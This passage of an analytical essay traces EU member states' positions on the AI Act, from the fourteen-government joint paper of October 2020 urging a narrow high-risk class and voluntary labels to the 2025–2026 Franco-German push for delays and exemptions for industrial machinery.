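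When the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, who had governed together in 2020, negotiated a new coalition in early 2025, they discussed making the Act more "innovation-friendly", according to a leaked memo described in Sifted's *German startups rally behind new government's bid to water down AI Act* (2025). At a summit in Berlin on 18 November 2025, France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said that France and Germany supported a one-year delay of the high-risk rules (Brandstätter, *12-month delay for EU AI Act's high-risk regime*, 2025). CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause* lists Sweden and Czechia among the supporters of a delay, and Spain and the Netherlands among its opponents.

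Le Hénanff argued that uncertainty about the Act was slowing innovation and that Europe could not let this happen while competing with the United States and China. Her German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, told the summit that companies should build products first and then seriously examine their safety, according to Euronews (2025). That is hard to reconcile with Germany's support in 2020 for checks before market entry. The day after the summit, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that included a delay.

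### The dispute over industrial AI

In 2026 Germany also tried to narrow the high-risk rules. The AI Act divides EU product laws into two lists. AI in products covered by the first list, which included machinery, medical devices and toys, has to meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. For products covered by the second, the requirements apply only once the EU has written them into the law for that sector. Supporters of the change wanted to move laws from the first list to the second so that manufacturers would not have to follow two sets of rules. At the Hannover Messe trade fair, Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised to free industry from a "restrictive framework", according to Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026).

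In a reply to the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, the German federal government said on 21 April that it wanted to avoid double regulation without lowering the level of protection, and to have manufacturers use the conformity procedures already common in their sector (Bundesregierung, 2026). It also wanted to remove some uses from the high-risk list, drop the separate assessment of effects on fundamental rights, and keep oversight of security authorities at national level.

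In 2020 the government had also favoured reusing existing procedures, but for product safety it had preferred a single law for all sectors, with exceptions where necessary, to avoid diverging rules in sectoral laws. It had also wanted the definition of AI to cover as many applications as possible, whereas now it wanted the Commission to clarify that simple statistical models, such as logistic regression, are not covered. Lenders have long used logistic regression for credit scoring, so this reading could exempt some scoring systems from the Act altogether.

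Many governments agreed that the overlap was a problem. Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules* reports that ten countries, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, called for clarification of how the Act and machinery law fit together. Moving whole product laws out of the directly applicable rules was more controversial. On 23 April 2026, Table.Media reported that the member states had rejected any weakening of the rules for industrial AI.

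Merz also lacked the full support of his coalition. Social Democratic members of parliament wrote to German members of the European Parliament urging them to vote against the exemptions, which they thought would weaken consumer protection, according to CADE's *German coalition split emerges over proposed changes to EU AI rules*.

The European Parliament nevertheless wanted to move the product laws, and the Council resisted. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* reports that negotiations broke down over this at about two in the morning. Foo (2026) reported the failure on 29 April in *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules*.

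The two sides reached a compromise on 7 May that took machinery out of the directly applicable rules but kept medical devices and toys in. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Council, Parliament agree to water down AI Act* notes that companies including Siemens and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML had asked for machinery to be excluded. According to Köver, the deal also limits how the Act applies where a sector's own safety law contains comparable AI rules. Parliament approved the changes on 16 June, as recorded in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June.

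Germany and France got at least the delay they had asked for. The rules for listed uses such as credit scoring will start 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in products a year later. Germany got only part of what it wanted on industrial AI, but machinery is one of its most important industries.

Machinery may still face AI requirements. Ståhl and Romani (2026) explain in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that the Commission has until August 2028 to write safeguards into machinery law. They worry about the period before then, and give the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and does not brake. Köver reports a similar objection from the consumer organisation BEUC, which also criticised a clause that apparently lets the Commission exempt more AI systems without a new law. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*,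 instead considers the high-risk rules excessive. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because, in her view, the EU has mainly given itself more time.

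## The joint paper of fourteen governments, October 2020

Germany wanted new duties for some AI below the high-risk level. It did not sign the Danish-led joint paper later in 2020, and the fourteen governments that did were more concerned with keeping the high-risk class small.

### From the D9+ to fourteen signatures

The joint paper grew out of the D9+, an informal alliance of digital ministers. According to CEPA, a think tank, the Swedish minister Ann Linde created the group in 2016 after a consultancy urged Europe's most digitally advanced smaller economies to work together. Ireland's Department of Enterprise (2021) says the group's core is the nine top-ranked countries in the Commission's Digital Economy and Society Index, and that a few others with similar ambitions have joined them. Their ministers generally meet twice a year, partly to influence EU digital regulation. CEPA says the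 group favoured technology but never set out to oppose regulation.

Denmark hosted a video conference of the group on 22 June 2020 (announced beforehand in The Nomad Today). Ten governments signed the resulting declaration, the D9+'s *Responsible AI enabling the economy towards a post COVID-19 world* (2020). They agreed that some uses of AI could pose serious risks and that Europe needed a single market for AI with a risk-based approach. They did not say how to define high risk, and they mentioned neither soft law nor a label. They said they would work with other member states on a joint position.

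Denmark and 13 other EU member states developed that position into a joint paper, *Innovative and Trustworthy AI*. All ten governments behind the declaration signed the paper: Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. France, Latvia, Portugal and Spain joined them. By 2023 the D9+ had twelve members, according to the Oireachtas (2023), Ireland's parliament. These were all the signatories except France and Latvia.

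Thirteen member states did not sign: Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. Most of the signatories were responsible for the economy, trade or digital affairs. None was a justice or interior minister, which may help explain why the joint paper does not discuss facial recognition or policing.

The joint paper is undated. It became known on 8 October 2020 through a report by *Politico*. The website AI-Regulation.com summarised the report as describing a request not to over-regulate AI.

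### Danish and Dutch ideas

Much of the joint paper resembles Denmark's reply to the White Paper, which the Danish business ministry sent to parliament with a cover note dated 17 June (Erhvervsministeriet, 2020). In that reply, the Danish Government had already asked for a review of existing law, for more weight on the probability of harm, and for a high-risk class that would be "the exception rather than the rule", a phrase that also appears in the joint paper. The fourteen governments also proposed using research, experiments and pilot projects to find out whether and where the law falls short. The Dutch cabinet described its "learning approach" in almost the same words.

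The signatories had previously differed on the sector-and-use test. Denmark had called the two conditions a good starting point because a closed list of sectors would be predictable, and Poland had accepted the test unchanged. The Dutch cabinet had doubted that sectors were a sensible criterion. In the joint paper, all three governments said that sector and use were not enough.

### The argument

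The fourteen governments first discussed the single market. They feared that diverging national rules would prevent companies from offering the same AI system across Europe. They wanted one EU framework instead, which they expected to help companies grow, support the economic recovery from the pandemic and make it easier for public bodies in different countries to cooperate.

The fourteen governments wanted the EU to review its existing law before writing new law. Where existing law did not deal with a specific risk to individuals or society, they wanted a "risk-based legislative framework" to protect public values and fundamental rights. They said new requirements should not overlap with old ones, and that all AI, whatever its risk level, would still have to comply with laws such as the GDPR.

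The fourteen governments argued that high-risk AI should be the exception. They said a test based only on sector and use would probably classify too much AI as a serious risk. They added that such a test would reflect the sectors and applications where people had already used AI, and could soon be out of date. They wanted an "objective methodology" that considered both the potential impact of a risk and its probability. They also asked for a clear definition of AI and for practical guidance, especially for small firms.

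Their worry that the test would cover too much is a little surprising, because Germany had complained that the same two-condition test left out too many risky uses. The fourteen may have expected the Commission to interpret both conditions broadly. They did not say whether they meant probability to be a third condition, which would shrink the class, or to replace the sector condition, which could enlarge it because AI in any sector might then qualify.

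The fourteen governments argued that people will not use AI they do not trust, but that burdensome requirements could hold back innovation. They therefore proposed soft law, including self-regulation and voluntary labels, along with technical standards. A European label would show citizens, companies and public authorities which AI was secure, responsible and ethical. If buyers preferred labelled products, companies would have a reason to do more than the law required, and European firms could compete globally as "the trustworthy alternative".

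This only works if buyers notice the label and act on it. In its own reply, the Danish government cited a 2019 Danish study in which over 80% of citizens said they would avoid shopping at places they suspected of handling their data irresponsibly, and 65% said a label would influence their choice. But people's stated intentions are weaker evidence than their purchases, and the study was about shopping, where customers can usually go elsewhere.

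### Credit scoring under this approach

Suppose a lender uses AI to score mortgage applicants. The fourteen governments would first look at existing law. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions with significant effects, and anti-discrimination laws also apply. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied its proposal for the AI Act, the European Banking Authority had also recently adopted guidelines on automated models for the financial institutions it covers. But the Commission found no sector-specific EU rules or guidance for unregulated companies that assess consumers' creditworthiness, so a review would have revealed a gap for at least those companies.

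The next step is to assess impact and probability. Being refused a mortgage has a large impact, but it is less clear which probability matters. If a system wrongly rejects one creditworthy applicant in a hundred, the risk to each is fairly small, but out of 100,000 it would wrongly reject about 1,000. Whether this counts as a serious risk depends on whether one looks at the individual or at everyone affected, and the joint paper does not settle this. The fourteen governments also set no threshold and did not say who should make the assessment.

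Denmark was more specific in its own reply. It wanted the assessment to cover both individual and societal risks, and to distinguish systems that decide by themselves from those that only support a human decision. A score that a loan officer considers alongside other evidence might then face lighter rules than one that triggers an automatic refusal. Developers and users would use an online tool to judge for themselves whether they needed certification.

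If credit scoring fell below the high-risk threshold, the lender could still seek a label. But the lender chooses the scoring system, so a label would help applicants only if they knew about it and could choose among several lenders. People with poor credit histories often have few lenders to choose from.

### Was it a call for soft law instead of regulation?

Press coverage often presented the paper as a call for soft law. Justicia's *EU nations call for ‘soft law solutions’ in future Artificial Intelligence regulation* (2020) also noted a possible conflict with Germany's position. IAPP's *EU regulators ponder potential avenues to address AI* reported that the fourteen governments were urging a "soft law approach". The summary of *Politico*'s article said more cautiously that they seemed to agree in part with companies that wanted mostly existing rules or flexible new instruments.

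The fourteen governments wanted soft law as a supplement to existing legislation, not as a replacement for all regulation. They welcomed the Commission's plan for a European framework, mentioned a certification procedure as part of it, and supported legislation where existing law left a gap. DIGITALEUROPE's *Fostering global collaboration towards trustworthy AI* (2020), a report on an industry association's roundtable, accordingly cites the joint paper as support for targeted changes to the law for high-risk uses.

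Denmark led the group, and its own reply is further evidence that it accepted binding rules. Denmark supported requirements for training data and records, and said that a doctor must have the final say when AI helps with a diagnosis. It also wanted high-risk AI to be assessed by bodies designated by the member states, and recertified after any significant change. This is stricter than the AI Act, which allows self-assessment for most of the high-risk uses it lists.

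Still, the press had reason to emphasise soft law. The fourteen governments explained in some detail what a label could achieve but listed no requirements for high-risk AI. Denmark had proposed a label only for low-risk AI, but the fourteen did not limit soft law in this way. A reader of the joint paper alone could reasonably conclude that the governments were more enthusiastic about voluntary measures than about the law.

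### The case for and against

The best argument for the approach is that lawmakers in 2020 knew little about which uses of AI would cause harm. A binding rule based on a wrong guess would impose costs on harmless products and could be slow to change, whereas governments could revise a voluntary scheme as they learned more. In its brief on the White Paper, the think tank cep made the related argument that binding requirements for high-risk AI and voluntary ones for the rest were proportionate, although it found the Commission's definition of high risk too imprecise. Denmark had also learned from the GDPR that companies need clear guidance when new obligations arrive.

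The main weakness of voluntary measures is that careless companies can decline them. Denmark agreed with the Commission that the label should bind companies that used it, but this would not affect companies that never applied.

Chander and Jakubowska criticised the joint paper in *Attention EU regulators* in October 2020. They worked for European Digital Rights, a network of civil rights groups, and wrote the article with the campaign group Access Now. They agreed that the EU needed an objective way to assess risk, but argued that the method should aim to protect people's rights, not to limit the number of systems classed as high-risk. They wanted mandatory human rights impact assessments for all uses of AI, which organisations would publish and others could challenge.

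They also pointed out that harm can be hard to prove. Someone who stays away from a protest because the city uses live facial recognition, for example, would struggle to measure the loss of freedom. A method based on impact and probability may give such harms too little weight. Waiting for pilot projects to reveal a gap in the law is also a problem, because the projects may miss these harms.

Chander and Jakubowska overstated the governments' position when they called it strongly anti-regulation. Their objection to relying only on soft law applies only to AI that the fourteen would not have classified as high-risk, though the fourteen wanted that to be most AI. The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation that then had 47 member states, was having a similar debate. Its Parliamentary Assembly did not trust soft law or self-regulation for AI and called for a legally binding instrument,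 according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe calls for international convention*.

### Brussels in October 2020

A week before the press report, on 1 and 2 October, the European Council (2020) had asked for a clear definition of high-risk AI, more investment and closer cooperation between research centres. The request for a definition closely matches the joint paper, but it came from the leaders of all 27 member states. They did not say whether the definition should be broad or narrow, so Germany could support the request as easily as Denmark could.

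On 9 October, the day after the press report, about 1,900 people followed the Commission's online AI Alliance Assembly. According to the European Commission's *Second European AI Alliance Assembly* (2020), Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, spoke mainly about the potential of industrial and public data. He wanted European companies to use this data to develop AI, and said that excellence and trust had to go together because people would otherwise remain sceptical.

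Ulrich Nußbaum, a state secretary in the German economics ministry, spoke for the Council presidency. According to the Commission's event report, he described innovation and trust in a border-free single market as "two sides of the same coin". He also said that Europe could lead in this area, inspire others globally and shape AI to its own benefit, so that it protects citizens, fosters progress and respects European values. The joint paper contains the same points in nearly the same order.

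Nußbaum's speech probably drew on the joint paper or shared a source with it. But the aims he repeated were general ones that hardly any government would dispute. The report of his speech does not mention soft law, a narrow high-risk class or a test based on probability, so it is not evidence that Germany had adopted the fourteen governments' requests.

The German presidency also wanted the member states to adopt conclusions on AI and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. One government objected to the term "gender equality" because neither the EU treaties nor the Charter uses the word "gender". Others refused to delete the term, pointing out that the Council had used it in recent documents. Germany therefore issued the text in its own name on 21 October, as *Presidency conclusions* (Council of the European Union, 2020). It recorded that 26 delegations supported the text or did not object,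 but did not name the remaining delegation.

The remaining dispute was not about AI policy. In the conclusions, the presidency wrote that AI systems had to meet specific requirements, and supported the Commission's plans for proportionate rules on human oversight and transparency. It also repeated Germany's call for clear legal requirements before any use of facial recognition. At least thirteen of the fourteen signatories of the joint paper supported this text or let it pass, less than two weeks after the press had reported their wish for soft law. Letting the text pass is weaker than agreeing with it, but it is still evidence against the idea that they opposed binding rules.

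### What became of the requests

In April 2021 the Commission proposed a single regulation, as the fourteen had wanted. It did not wait for pilot projects to reveal gaps in existing law. The Commission's *Fostering a European approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2021) argued that existing legislation was insufficient for certain high risks and that the consultation had largely confirmed this.

The Commission also dropped the sector-and-use test. It said classification would depend on a system's intended purpose and on the severity and probability of possible harm, much as the fourteen had suggested. But in practice it proposed a list of uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness. Lawmakers considered probability when deciding what to list, but a lender with a listed system could not avoid the requirements by showing that its own system was unlikely to cause harm. The Commission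 would be able to add uses, but only in areas already set out in the law, so the list was less flexible than the method the fourteen had described.

The final AI Act is closer to their request in one respect, because lawmakers added an exemption during the negotiations for listed uses that do not pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It can apply, for example, if a system only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. This resembles Denmark's distinction between systems that decide and those that support a decision. However, the exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their finances or behaviour. Credit scoring normally involves profiling, so a lender could rarely use the exemption, even if a loan officer made the final decision.

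The Commission did not adopt the voluntary label, a common European quality mark that the fourteen governments had hoped would bring a competitive advantage. In its impact assessment, it considered the label as an alternative to mandatory requirements. Authorities could have suspended the label or fined companies that broke its rules. The Commission thought this could gradually increase trust but would do too little for legal certainty and a single market. It chose mandatory requirements for high-risk AI and voluntary codes of conduct for other AI.

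These similarities do not show that the joint paper changed the law. The best evidence for its influence is the timing. On 27 October 2020, less than three weeks after the press report, Commission Vice-President Margrethe Vestager confirmed that the Commission intended to define high-risk AI by use alone, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Commission is abandoning idea of cumulative criteria* (2020). But "confirmed" suggests the intention was already known, and removing the sector condition does not by itself make the high-risk class smaller.

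Many others had also criticised the definition:

- In June 2020 the Information Technology Industry Council, a lobby group, suggested taking the probability and irreversibility of harm into account, as Stolton (2020) reported.
- In July the European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and other groups, recommended revising it, according to Agence Europe's *EESC recommends that definition of risk related to artificial intelligence be reviewed*.
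- At the assembly on 9 October, Christiane Wendehorst of the University of Vienna doubted that sectors were a good basis for regulation, as the University of Vienna's *2nd European AI Alliance Assembly* records.

The Dutch and German governments had raised objections of their own. The Commission's account of the political background to the proposal cited the European Council's request and the German presidency's conclusions, but not the joint paper. The fourteen governments may still have influenced the proposal through meetings and private contacts. They could influence the final text more directly when they negotiated it in the Council, but by then they were bargaining with the other member states and the European Parliament over a different draft.
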